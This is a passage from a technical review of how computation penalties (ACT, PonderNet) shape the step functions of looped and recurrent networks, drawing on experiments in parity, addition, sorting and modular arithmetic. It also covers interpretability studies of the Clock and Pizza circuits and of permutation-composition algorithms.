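Without a penalty, the two step functions tie, and training may end up with either. Any penalty, even one too small to make the old network stop sooner, makes the new function better. Its advantage grows with τ until τ = 0.40, where the old network also stops after one step, and then stays at 0.55. Beyond that point both networks have the same ponder cost, so a heavier penalty adds no further pressure to restructure. The ordinary pressure to answer accurately remains, now concentrated on the first step.

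These break-even points assume that all the weight is on one step. ACT can spread the weight across steps, so the change is gradual. Suppose the outputs are scores that a sigmoid turns into a probability after averaging. The loss is fairly flat around a confident correct answer, so moving a little weight from step 3 to step 2 barely raises it at first, and h₂ starts to rise at a τ of about 0.07. But the network only drops its third step at about 0.26. Between these values, the step count stays at three while more and more of the training signal moves to step 2. An unchanged ponder time therefore doesn't prove that the penalty has had no effect on the step function.

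### What can block restructuring

The new step function replaces the old one only if training can reach it through small changes that each lower the loss. A network that computes the parity of 16 bits one bit at a time might begin to process two bits per step but make a mistake in 10% of those steps. After eight steps, its answer would be right only if it had made an even number of mistakes, which happens about 58% of the time. A nearly complete merger of steps would therefore do little better than guessing. The network could perhaps keep the old scan while the new one develops in spare units, but the new scan would have to become very reliable before it improved the answer much.

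*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers* gives evidence that training may not reliably find a good solution even when one exists. Looped transformers trained on binary addition did about equally well on numbers of the lengths seen in training, but some runs also worked on much longer numbers, while others failed on numbers only slightly longer. This variation remained when all runs had the same random initialization, and also when they had the same order of training data. Whether a ponder cost leads to a new algorithm may also depend on the seed.

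The penalty can also act before the network has learned an algorithm. At the start of training, the network guesses the answer to a parity problem at every step, so no step is reliably better than another. The first term of ACT's gradient is then mostly noise, while the −τ term steadily pushes up every halting value before the last. Graves's networks also start close to the minimum of one step. He set the halting unit's bias b to 1 to prevent very long runs early in training, which gives halting values of around 0.73 and so about two steps. If a network falls to one step on every input, its only halting value is the last one, which gets no gradient. Nothing then pushes the network to take more steps, though the halting value may still drift as the step function changes. Some of his networks did end up at one step under heavy penalties.

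PonderNet-style losses have a related problem. A step with little stopping probability gets little training, so its answers stay poor, and training then lowers its stopping probability further. In one run in *Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of looped language models, the halting unit stopped using the middle of three exits, and the loss there rose to about 10 nats, equivalent to giving the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Each loop in that run also had some small weights of its own, which may have made it easier for one exit to get worse while the others improved. The fix was to mix the stopping probabilities with a small uniform share when weighting the losses, so that every exit kept at least 1.67% of the weight.

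Putting too much loss weight on early steps can damage the later ones. When Popescu and colleagues put 70% of the fixed loss weight on the first loop, the later states got worse and extra loops stopped helping. Joint training with a halting unit also did harm. One jointly trained model got only 76.1% of expressions right even when it ran all six loops, while a model trained with the same prior as fixed loss weights got 100%. Freezing a jointly trained model and fitting a new halting unit to it didn't help, which suggests that the problem was in the step function.

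### Avoiding the penalty by scaling outputs

A network may also keep its slow algorithm and still reduce the penalty, as Graves's networks did when he penalized their expected stopping time. Suppose the first halting value is 0.98, the next eight are zero and the tenth is 1. The network always runs for ten steps, but the expected number is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18. The tenth output has a weight of only 0.02 in the average, so the network makes it 50 times larger, which gives it as much influence as a normal-sized output with full weight.

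In an online discussion of speed priors, one participant suggested using an ACT-like scheme to penalise computation by gradient descent. Another raised the same worry, that later steps could scale up their outputs to compensate for the small weights on those outputs. The first wondered how easy that would be when late steps share their parameters with early ones. The other replied tentatively that a step count might be useful to many such networks, which could then treat late steps differently.

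Graves's result suggests that shared weights offer little protection, since his method uses the same step function and output weights at every step. A network doesn't need a counter, because a step function that doubles one part of the state each time makes that part 512 times larger at step 10 than at step 1. Limiting size is a better defence. Most transformers rescale the state to a standard size before producing an output, which makes the trick harder. Averaging probabilities instead of raw scores would block it, because a probability can't exceed one.

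Scaling up a late output has its full benefit only when the loss penalizes expected steps and also averages the outputs. ACT averages the outputs, but its final ponder cost, N + R, includes every step the network runs. Scaling up a late output can reduce only R, so it lowers the loss by at most τ, the penalty for one step. PonderNet penalizes expected steps, as the expansion of its KL term shows, but it computes a separate loss for each output. In the ten-step example, a first answer that is no better than a guess has a loss of about 0.69, and PonderNet gives that loss a weight of 98% however large the tenth output is.

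## Experiments that varied the penalty and measured steps and errors

In 2016 Graves trained 20 networks at each of several dozen penalty strengths between 0.0001 and 1, and recorded their error rates and step counts. Later experiments used newer architectures and other losses, but mostly recorded the same two quantities. Step counts can rule out an algorithm that would need more steps than the network took, but they rarely identify which algorithm the network uses.

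### Parity

Graves's parity network had one hidden layer of 128 units, which ACT could apply to the 64-element vector up to 100 times. Without ACT, the network had to answer after one step and got almost 40% of the vectors wrong, while guessing would get 50% wrong. With ACT and a time penalty τ of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%. Networks with lower penalties learned faster and made fewer errors. But the networks with low penalties differed widely in how many steps they took, and Graves concluded that training can find many correct solutions with very different running times. A difference between two networks trained with different penalties may therefore come from the seed rather than the penalty.

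At intermediate penalties, ponder time grew roughly in proportion to the number of bits in the input, and generally more slowly when the penalty was higher. Networks with very high penalties took about the same number of steps on every vector, and their errors rose sharply with the number of bits, as did those of networks without ACT. Some networks with very low penalties took far more steps once the input passed about 32 bits, which suggested to Graves that the algorithm they had learned was inefficient.

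The slopes fit Graves's conjecture that networks trained with a higher τ process larger chunks per step, which would mean that the penalty merges steps. A network that handles c bits per step needs 1/c of a step for each extra bit, so larger chunks give a shallower line. Neither a tree nor a count would give a straight, rising line.

Wasted steps could also explain the slopes. A network trained with a low penalty might use two steps on each chunk where one would do, and a higher penalty might remove the spare step without changing the size of the chunks. That would reduce ponder time by as much as doubling the chunk size would.

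Graves also had no network that could take many steps without a penalty. His lowest penalty was 0.0001, and his networks without ACT took only one step. Banino and colleagues added this case when they compared PonderNet with ACT on the same task. They trained ACT networks with the penalty τ set to zero and to 19 values between 0.0002 and 0.02. ACT solved parity at only a few of these settings, and even there the results varied greatly between seeds. Graves's networks had averaged less than 5% error over that whole range of penalties. Banino and colleagues used the same architecture, but their learning rate was three times as high and they capped the networks at 20 steps instead of 100. The lower cap may have hurt the networks with low penalties most, since those tend to take many steps.

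PonderNet was more accurate than ACT and used fewer steps. With β at 0.01, it failed only when λp was 0.9, which corresponds to a prior mean of about 1.1 steps. When λp was 0.1, the prior mean was ten steps, but the trained networks used about three. The formula in the previous section gives a penalty of only about 0.001 per expected step at that setting. The drop from ten steps to three may therefore be due more to PonderNet's task loss, which rewards good early answers, than to the penalty.

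To scan 64 elements in three steps, the network would have to take in about 22 of them in at least one step. Even if every element is 1 or −1, 22 elements can form 2²² patterns, or about 4.2 million, which is far too many for a layer of 128 units to store as a lookup table. The network would therefore need a more compact rule for each step, such as counting.

But a network that can count the ones among 22 elements may be able to count them among all 64. In principle, a network of this size could do so in two steps. In the first, 64 of its units each detect whether one particular element is a 1. In the second, the other 64 units check whether the total is at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to 64. The output then alternately adds and subtracts the results, which gives 1 for an odd total and 0 for an even one. So a network that takes three steps could be counting the ones or working in chunks,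 and Banino and colleagues did not examine the mechanism.

A harder test used vectors of 96 elements, with at most 48 nonzero in training and 49 to 96 nonzero in testing. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate and took about five steps, while ACT did no better than chance. A network that simply counted the ones would reach totals in the test that were rare in training, and the counting networks of Liu and colleagues failed on such totals. PonderNet's success is therefore some evidence that it does not simply count the ones.

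The networks averaged about 21 elements per step on 64-element vectors, which took three steps, and about 19 on 96-element vectors, which took five. These similar ratios don't establish a fixed chunk size, because the step counts come from different networks trained on vectors of different lengths, not from one network adding steps to process more chunks. The result does rule out a scan of one element at a time, but it doesn't support either shortening or restructuring, because Banino and colleagues didn't compare the computation with that of a slower network.

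### Logic, addition and sorting

Graves found similar signs of chunking on a logic task. Each input held two bits and one to ten logic gates, which the network had to apply in order, feeding each result into the next. A network without ACT got about 20% of the sequences wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. When the penalty τ was 0.01 or lower, networks with ACT made almost no errors. At high penalties, ponder time fell to one step and the networks behaved like those without ACT.

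The networks with the lowest penalties clustered around five or six steps, close to the average of 5.5 gates per input, as they would if they computed one gate per step. Graves suggested that faster networks had learned a single combined truth table for several gates in a row. The error rate of networks with high penalties rose abruptly beyond five gates, so five may be about as many as a network could combine in one operation.

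But ponder time on this task was not just a count of operations. Some networks took more than ten steps on inputs with only one gate, and most of those steps can't have been necessary. Graves thought the networks might use one kind of solution for up to five gates and another for longer inputs. Whatever the reason, a penalty that removed the unnecessary steps could greatly reduce ponder time even if the network merged no gates.

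Addition is the best example in Graves's results of a penalty trimming an existing procedure. The networks received up to five numbers, each of up to five digits, and kept a running total. They solved the task perfectly at every penalty. Ponder time grew about linearly with the number of digits, and at the highest penalties each extra digit took about one more step, as in addition on paper. Higher penalties also reduced the number of training examples the networks needed, the opposite of the result on parity.

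The slope stopped near one step per digit, although a network could in principle go faster by adding two digit positions per step. That would be much harder to learn by rote, because one position has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible combinations of two digits and a carry, while two positions have 100 × 100 × 2 = 20,000. The penalty seems to have removed wasted steps until further savings were too difficult.

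Still, a slope of one doesn't show which procedure the network uses. It could work through the digits from right to left, as people do, or it could compute all the digit sums in its first step and use the remaining steps to pass carries along. Both procedures take about one step per digit, but their intermediate results differ, so a network trained with a penalty could learn a different procedure from one trained without it and still take the same number of steps.

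On sorting, ACT cut the error rate from about 12% to about 6% at the best penalty, but the best networks used roughly nine times as much computation as those without ACT. The number of steps per input grew more slowly than the length of the list. Graves could not tell whether the growth was logarithmic, as it would be if the network were as efficient as the best general sorting methods.

Graves also plotted when one network, trained with τ at 0.001, took its steps. It pondered little while most of the numbers arrived, and then its ponder time jumped near the end of the list. He presumed that it made most of its comparisons there. This suggests that the network stores the list before sorting it, rather than inserting each number into place as it arrives. Because the plots cover only one penalty, they can't show whether a heavier penalty would have changed this pattern.

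### Ponder time during training

A network could learn a fast algorithm from the start, or learn a slow one and speed it up later. Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, tracked accuracy and ponder time throughout training. For modular arithmetic, they trained looped transformers with about five million parameters on expressions modulo 23 with 3 to 16 operations. The networks could take up to 14 steps.

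Their loss has the same form as PonderNet's, and the values they used for this task give a penalty of about 0.022 per expected step. They built one version of the network with online halting, which computes after each step whether to continue, and another with early halting, which uses the input to set the number of steps before the loop begins.

Training had two phases. In the first, accuracy rose and ponder time climbed quickly, often almost to the cap. In the second, ponder time fell while accuracy held. So the penalty did not force these networks down to one step before they had learned anything, which is a risk with ACT. The networks also learned easy expressions before hard ones.

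This order makes it plausible that the networks shortened their algorithms. Once a network has a working algorithm, the easiest steps to drop are those that no longer affect the answer. But the step function kept learning in the second phase, so it may have learned to do more in each step. Moosa and colleagues recorded how many steps the networks took, but not whether they computed the same intermediate results in both phases. They also used only one penalty strength for each task, so their results don't show how a heavier penalty would change the second phase.

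In both versions, ponder time rose with the number of operations, and the online version reached the same accuracy with fewer steps. Ponder time also rose with input size on 23 textbook problems, including sorting. Accuracy on these problems fell sharply at sizes missing from the training data, even sizes between those the networks had seen. Moosa and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned solutions specific to each size, rather than a general procedure that they ran for longer on larger inputs.

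Accuracy also dropped steeply on expressions longer than 16 operations. The online version did somewhat better than the early one, but a looped transformer without adaptive halting and an ordinary transformer failed too. A step count that grows steadily with difficulty is therefore poor evidence of a general algorithm, and Graves's slopes are weaker evidence about chunking for the same reason.

The early version's step counts suggest where it evaluates an expression. Moosa and colleagues wrote the expressions in prefix notation, which puts each operator before its two operands, so that "+ × 3 4 5" means 3 × 4 + 5. The network set the number of steps separately for each symbol. It took the most steps on operators that came right after a completed left-hand operand. In the formula that Moosa and colleagues fitted to these step counts, each extra operation in that operand adds about 0.6 of a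 step.

This suggests that the network works out parts of the expression as it reads, rather than waiting until the end. If all those steps did useful work, 0.6 of a step per operation would mean that the network handled more than one operation per step. However, the formula accounts for only about 63% of the variation, and it doesn't show what the network stores after each step, only where the steps fall. The early version could simply have learned that long operands tend to need more work.

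Moosa and colleagues compared the two versions more closely on a different task. The network received a graph of up to 30 nodes and had to list every node that a given node depended on, in the order of a depth-first search, which follows each branch to its end before turning back. The researchers used linear regression to relate the expected number of steps on each answer symbol to features of the graph and the search, controlling for graph size.

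| Feature | Early halting | Online halting |
|---|---|---|
| Number of nodes that depend on this one | +0.134 | +0.168 |
| Depth of the search at this point | −0.005 | +0.302 |
| Number of nodes waiting in the search | +0.047 | +0.171 |
| Number of nodes newly made available | −0.079 | −0.286 |

The number of dependents is a fixed property of the graph, while the other three features change as the search proceeds. Moosa and colleagues concluded that early halting relies on the graph's structure and online halting follows the search's progress. The coefficients support a slightly different reading, in which online halting responds to the number of dependents at least as strongly as early halting does, and also responds to the other three features.

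The two versions had the same penalty, so the difference must come from when the network stops. If an experiment changed both the halting method and the penalty, researchers could therefore mistake the effect of one for that of the other. The regression is not evidence for either shortening or restructuring, because it relates the halting decision to the state of an ideal search, and a network could track that state without carrying out the same search.

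### Separating the stopping rule from the step function

Popescu and colleagues came closer to measuring the two effects separately. Their networks for modular expressions applied a block of four transformer layers up to six times. After training the networks that had fixed loss weights and no halting unit, they added a rule that stops the loop when the best answer's score exceeds the second best's by some margin. The rule doesn't change the weights, so any loops it saves come only from shortening the computation.

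The table gives the average number of loops needed to reach 95% accuracy.

| Loss weights during training | Same number of loops for every input | Stop when confident |
|---|---|---|
| Equal on all six loops | 4.50 | 2.19 |
| Mostly on early loops | 2.50 | 1.38 |

From left to right, the network stays the same but stops sooner on easy inputs, which saves just over half the loops with equal weights. From top to bottom, the stopping rule stays the same but the step function changes, which saves nearly half. Together, the two changes bring the average down to 1.38 loops. These are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of up to 0.71 loops, so the exact savings are uncertain.

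The difference between the rows is the clearest behavioural evidence in these experiments against pure shortening. The network with more weight on early loops may have merged steps, found a different method, or followed the same method with fewer mistakes. Answer accuracy can't distinguish these possibilities.

Like a ponder cost, the fixed weights train early answers more strongly, but they are not a penalty. Popescu and colleagues also trained networks with halting units and PonderNet-style losses. With a uniform prior, which does not favour early stopping, a network with a simple halting unit needed 4.49 loops on average to reach 95% accuracy. With a geometric prior and λp at 0.3, it needed 2.80. With a larger halting unit, the averages were 4.30 for the uniform prior and 3.58 for the geometric prior. A prior that favours few steps therefore reduced ponder time, though less than the confidence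 rule did on networks with fixed weights.

Popescu and colleagues tested whether the halting unit had changed more than the stopping time by ignoring it and reading out the answer after every loop. The accuracy curves differed from those of networks trained with fixed weights. In many settings the early answers were worse, and most of the improvement came in later loops. The halting units gave harder expressions more loops, but the extra loops helped only if the later states were accurate, and sometimes they were not.

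So training with a halting unit changed the step function but did not produce an algorithm that needed less computation. These curves compare a learned halting unit with fixed weights, so they can't show how much of the change came from the penalty. Popescu and colleagues did vary β. At low values, the unit spread its stopping probability over several loops, while high values pulled it towards the prior until it stopped at nearly the same point on every input. A very high β may therefore remove the differences between easy and hard inputs that make adaptive stopping useful.

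Their parity experiment shows the effect of the prior when far fewer steps can be saved. Looped transformers learned to compute the parity of strings of 1 to 40 bits, again with a maximum of six loops.

| Training | Prior or weights | Accuracy | Average loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed loss weights | Uniform | 99.6% | 1.30 |
| Fixed loss weights | Geometric | 99.0% | 1.24 |
| Simple halting unit | Uniform | 99.6% | 1.77 |
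| Simple halting unit | Geometric | 98.8% | 1.42 |
| Larger halting unit | Uniform | 99.6% | 2.37 |
| Larger halting unit | Geometric | 98.7% | 2.28 |

The geometric prior lowered the average in every pair, but the difference was large compared with the variation between seeds only for the simple halting unit. The longest strings had 40 bits and the networks had at most six loops, so none of them can have scanned those strings one bit per loop. Even with equal weights on all loops, 1.3 loops were enough on average. The networks had evidently learned a parallel method, or one with very large chunks, without extra pressure to answer early. The penalty then had almost no serial steps to remove, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether it can turn a slow parity algorithm into a fast one.

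### A penalty on a frozen network

In the experiments so far, a penalty could affect the step function as well as the halting unit. In *RecurTrace*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested penalties with almost all of the computation fixed. They looped three middle layers of the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a pretrained language model. They froze the original weights and trained only small added modules, including a halting unit. For comparison with their own method, they also trained the halting unit with ACT and PonderNet penalties at strengths of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.

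All six combinations collapsed to an average of one loop. On MathQA, a set of math word problems, one loop gave 50.0% accuracy, while running two loops on every problem gave 54.7%. When the researchers forced the ACT and PonderNet versions to run at least two loops, the models never ran more than two.

Wang and colleagues think the penalties made the models stop after one loop because few inputs benefit from more, so a general pressure to stop outweighs the signal from the inputs that do. It is less obvious why this should happen even at a penalty strength of 0.001, where a very small reduction in loss would offset the penalty for a second loop. Their own halting unit, which had no penalty and learned to predict whether another loop would lower the loss, also mostly stopped after one loop unless they forced it to take two, so something other than the ponder cost probably contributed to the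 collapse.

Because the looped layers were frozen, the penalties could remove loops but had little opportunity to restructure the computation. Accuracy fell when they removed loops. The result shows shortening that goes too far, but it came from the experiment's design, so it doesn't show what a penalty would do to a network that is free to learn a new step function. Wang and colleagues also attribute the collapse to adding penalty-based halting to a frozen model, and say it does not refute either method when the whole network is trained together.

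### Learning to stop without a ponder cost

A network can also learn when to stop without a penalty on the number of steps, as in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*. The halting unit in that paper produces a probability for each possible number of loops. For each training example, the method samples one number according to these probabilities, runs the network for that many loops and computes the loss only on the final answer. It then uses reinforcement learning to make loop counts with low loss more likely, with a bonus for randomness that keeps the sampled counts varied.

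The main task was binary addition. The researchers trained the networks on numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 60. They compared learned stopping with a fixed 20 loops, one loop per digit, and random variation around one loop per digit. They usually counted a network as correct if it gave the right answer at any loop count. This measures whether a network can compute the answer, separately from whether it stops at the right time.

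On long numbers, the standard deviation between runs was 8.7 percentage points for the fixed schedule and 12.2 for the schedule tied to length. It was below one point for ordinary transformers, but only because they all failed on long numbers. Raising the fixed number of loops from 10 to 20 extended the average network's range but made the runs less consistent.

Varying the number of loops at random during training made the runs much more alike. Varying it by up to five loops in either direction also improved typical accuracy on long numbers, but varying it by up to ten improved it less. Learned stopping had the highest accuracy and the smallest variation between runs on addition and on two of the three other tasks. However, networks trained with it could also consistently learn a computation that failed on longer inputs.

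The random schedules also affected how safely a network could stop early. Networks trained with exactly one loop per digit were often accurate only near that loop count, and their answers kept changing from one loop to the next. Networks trained with random variation settled on an answer sooner and stayed correct over a wider range of loop counts. Adding a penalty to these networks could remove the loops after the answer had settled without changing the rest of the algorithm. Networks trained with exactly one loop per digit have fewer loops to spare, so a penalty would either change the computation or cause more errors.

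These experiments had no ponder cost, so they don't show whether one shortens a network's computation or restructures it. They do show that the number of loops used in training influences which computation a network learns. They also show that comparing steps and errors can miss differences between algorithms. If the researchers had tested only the lengths used in training, networks that behave completely differently at 60 digits would have seemed to run the same algorithm.

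## Reverse-engineered networks trained without a ponder cost

The small networks that researchers have reverse-engineered most thoroughly were trained without a ponder cost. They are the baseline for judging what a penalty changes, and they show how much the algorithm varies when the penalty stays the same. Training didn't penalize extra steps, but most of these networks have a fixed number of layers and can't take any.

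### Adding numbers on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113. The transformer places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. With a modulus of 7, for example, 5 + 4 gives 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7.

Seven numbers spaced evenly around a circle are 51.4° apart, which puts 5 at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The network's embedding, the list of values that represents each input inside the network, contains the cosine and sine of the angle rather than the angle itself. These are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4.

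The attention and feed-forward parts then compute the cosine and sine of the combined angle, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

For 5 and 4, the results are −0.22 and 0.97. That is the point at 102.9°, where the number 2 sits.

Finally, the network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1 and the others score less.

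| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

On one circle, 1 and 3 come fairly close to the right answer. With a modulus of 113, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, consecutive numbers are k times as far apart, so different wrong answers come close on each circle. In the table, adding a second circle raises the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies.

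They tested this account by replacing the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five predicted cosine waves. The sum explained 95% of the variation in the scores, and the replacement lowered the loss on unseen pairs. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the other frequencies improved it slightly.

The network trained on 30% of all pairs and soon memorised them, but it needed about 10,000 passes through the data to learn to add pairs it had not seen. During that time the circle circuit grew gradually alongside the memorised answers. Weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small, then removed the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes their removal to their greater complexity, which weight decay disfavours. Without such a penalty, Nanda and colleagues' networks did not make the late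 jump to correct answers on new pairs.

This is a useful precedent because weight decay helped replace one algorithm with another even though it carries no information about addition. Unlike a ponder cost, however, weight decay acts directly on every weight.

### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) names this circuit the Clock and reports that other networks add numbers with a different circuit, which it calls the Pizza. Both circuits begin by placing the inputs on a circle. The Clock then multiplies the cosines and sines of one input by those of the other, as in the identities above. Attention makes this possible because it multiplies information from one position by a weight that can depend on another position.

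The Pizza instead averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. With a modulus of 7, the midpoint of 5 and 4 lies at 231.4°. The pair 1 and 1, which also sums to 2, has its midpoint in the opposite direction, at 51.4°. Every pair that sums to 2 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network therefore has to identify the line while ignoring which side of the centre the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which the feed-forward part can compute easily.

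The Pizza's weakness is that some midpoints lie close to the centre, where all the lines meet. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of 5 and 4 is 0.90 from the centre, but the midpoint of 3 and 6 is 0.22 from it, so the network has a much weaker signal for 3 + 6. Using several circles helps because inputs that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut a Pizza network down to its main circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while a Clock network with three circles got 100%.

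Two measures distinguish the circuits automatically:

- **Gradient symmetricity** compares how a score responds to small changes in the embeddings of the two inputs. The Pizza adds the embeddings together, so it responds to both in the same way, but the Clock generally does not. The average similarity was 99% in a typical Pizza network and 33% in a typical Clock network.
- **Distance irrelevance** measures how much the score of the right answer still varies among pairs whose inputs are the same distance apart. A value near 0 means that the distance explains nearly all the variation, as the Pizza's weakness predicts. The same two networks had values of 0.17 and 0.85.

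Zhong and colleagues changed which circuit networks learned by varying the strength of attention. At a setting of 0, attention gives every position the same fixed weight and can't multiply the inputs together. At 1, it works normally. One-layer transformers learned the Pizza at low settings and the Clock at high ones, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. Zhong and colleagues think this is because extra width strengthens the feed-forward part more than attention.

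However, the boundary is only a tendency. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues obtained a Pizza network with normal attention and a width of 1,024. In another network, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training, and the Clock gradually replaced it. A network can therefore change its circuit during training while its loss function stays the same.

Most of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained used neither circuit in its pure form. Among the one-layer transformers that answered every unseen pair correctly, 34% placed the numbers on circles, and with two to four layers the share was 6% to 12%. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain how most of these networks worked.

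The Clock and the Pizza also show why a comparison of circuits has to specify whether it covers the weights or the states between steps. If a looped transformer used a single layer as its step function, both circuits would hold the sum after one step. Their states between steps would therefore match, even though their weights would differ greatly. Switching between the circuits would not reduce the ponder cost, since both take one step.

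### One algorithm or several?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same general algorithm. It compares this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91, which is 7 × 13, leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder means the number is 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second means it is 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both lists.

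A prime modulus such as 113 has no factors to use in this way. According to McCracken and colleagues, networks narrow down the answer with groups of numbers that are close together on a circle. In the example with a modulus of 7, the neighbours of 2 on the first circle are 1 and 3. On the circle with frequency 2, the order is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, so the neighbours of 2 are 5 and 6. Only 2 is in both {1, 2, 3} and {5, 2, 6}. Real networks add up graded scores instead of intersecting lists, which is why McCracken and colleagues call the algorithm approximate.

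The number of circles a network needs can be proved to grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, assuming that its units compute idealised waves. For a modulus of 113, the formula from the proof gives at least a 50% chance that four random frequencies are enough for the right answer to beat every wrong one by more than a tenth of its own score. In experiments on networks of one to four layers, with many settings and moduli, the number of frequencies grew roughly as predicted in Clock, Pizza and plain feed-forward networks. In many of these networks, replacing the units with fitted waves did not reduce accuracy.

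Some results fit the pattern less well. Feed-forward networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learned about half as many frequencies as the modulus, or about 30 for a modulus of 59. Adding a trainable embedding or another layer reduced this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. They also had to fit more complicated waves to the later layers of transformers than to the first.

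McCracken and colleagues accept that very different circuits can carry out the abstract algorithm, so their claim is consistent with the measurements of Zhong and colleagues. The two groups disagree about how much detail belongs in the description of an algorithm. Researchers studying ponder costs would also have to decide this. If a penalty turned a Clock into a Pizza, Zhong and colleagues would call the result a different algorithm, but McCracken and colleagues would not.

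Sometimes an apparent difference comes from the analysis itself. Researchers who studied multiplication modulo a prime found nearly every frequency in their networks, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to how they ordered the numbers on a circle. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, starting from 3⁰. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up 3⁵, which is 5. Arranging the numbers by exponent left only a few frequencies and showed that the network multiplies by adding exponents on a circle.

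Circuits of this kind also appear in different architectures. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports one in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images. The recurrent network that Rangamani (2025) describes in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* is more relevant to ponder costs. It applied the same weights three times, once each for the first number, the second number and the equals sign.

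This network added modulo 113 with six frequencies. Its final state contained the cosine and sine of the combined angle on each circle, with errors of less than 2%. This close fit suggests the Clock more than the Pizza, whose signal would vary with the distance between the inputs, but Rangamani did not apply the measures that distinguish the two. Accuracy stayed at 99.4% or higher when any one frequency was removed, but fell to 87.3% with three removed, 28.3% with four, and chance with all six. Removing a single part is therefore a poor test of whether the network uses it, because the other parts can compensate.

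Other training runs, including some with more data, used the same overall circuit but with six to eight frequencies. So a network that reuses its weights can learn angle addition without a ponder cost. But because Rangamani's network always took one step per symbol, we can't tell from it what a network would do with extra steps.

### Two ways to compose permutations

Li and colleagues studied a longer computation than adding two numbers. GPT-2 and Pythia transformers read 100 permutations of either three or five objects and had to give the order of the objects after each one. Some models learned the associative scan, which combines neighbouring results in a tree. Others learned to find the parity of the combined permutation first and then work out the rest with a scan.

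Activation patching can reveal a scan because it shows how far information has travelled after each layer. Li and colleagues changed the first permutation in a sequence so that the final answer changed. They then ran the model on the changed sequence, but after a chosen layer they replaced the states at the first few positions with those from the original run. If this restored the original answer, the relevant information about the first permutation was still within those positions. For a sequence of eight permutations, the idealised algorithms predict the following:

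| Where the states are copied | Positions to restore, serial scan | Positions to restore, associative scan |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 2 | 2 |
| After layer 2 | 3 | 4 |
| After layer 3 | 4 | 8 |

A serial scan moves the running result along by one position per layer, while in an associative scan the distance doubles with each layer. Li and colleagues found the doubling pattern in both groups of models.

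Changing a permutation's parity separated the two groups of models. Both groups showed the doubling pattern when the old and new permutations had the same parity. When the parities differed, the final position in the models that compute parity first already held the parity of the changed sequence by about layers 3 to 5. Restoring the earlier positions after that brought back other information about the original answer, but the answer still had the wrong parity.

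Probes separated the models into the same two groups. In the parity-first models, a probe could read the parity of the final arrangement from an early layer, long before another could read the arrangement itself. Three objects have six arrangements, three of each parity, and after about two layers the arrangement probe gave the right one a probability of about a third, as expected if only the parity is known. In models that used only the scan, the parity probe succeeded at the last layer or not at all. Under the definitions used for ponder costs, the parity-first method counts as a replaced algorithm, because the early parity is an intermediate result that the plain scan never holds.

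Li and colleagues found no model that used a serial scan, which is unsurprising because a model with a dozen layers can't process 100 permutations at one per layer. They also found none that solved the three-object task in a constant number of layers, although a method for doing so exists. They caution that although any model using one of the algorithms would show its patterns, the patterns don't prove that a model uses exactly that algorithm.

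The choice of algorithm affected performance outside the training range. Models that used the plain scan generally handled longer sequences better. The parity-first models still got the parity of the answer right at lengths where they got the full answer wrong.

### What steers the choice

GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two algorithms, with or without pretraining on text prediction. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the plain scan, while those that started from random weights tended to learn the parity-first method. Model size had little effect. For some models, changing the order of the training examples was enough to change which algorithm they learned.

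Li and colleagues could also influence which method a model learned by adding an earlier stage of training. Models that first learned to predict only the parity of the answer later used the parity-first method, including pretrained Pythia models. When models started from random weights and first learned to predict the next symbol in artificial documents, where certain permutations tended to occur together, they always learned the plain scan. Documents of uniformly random permutations did not have this effect.

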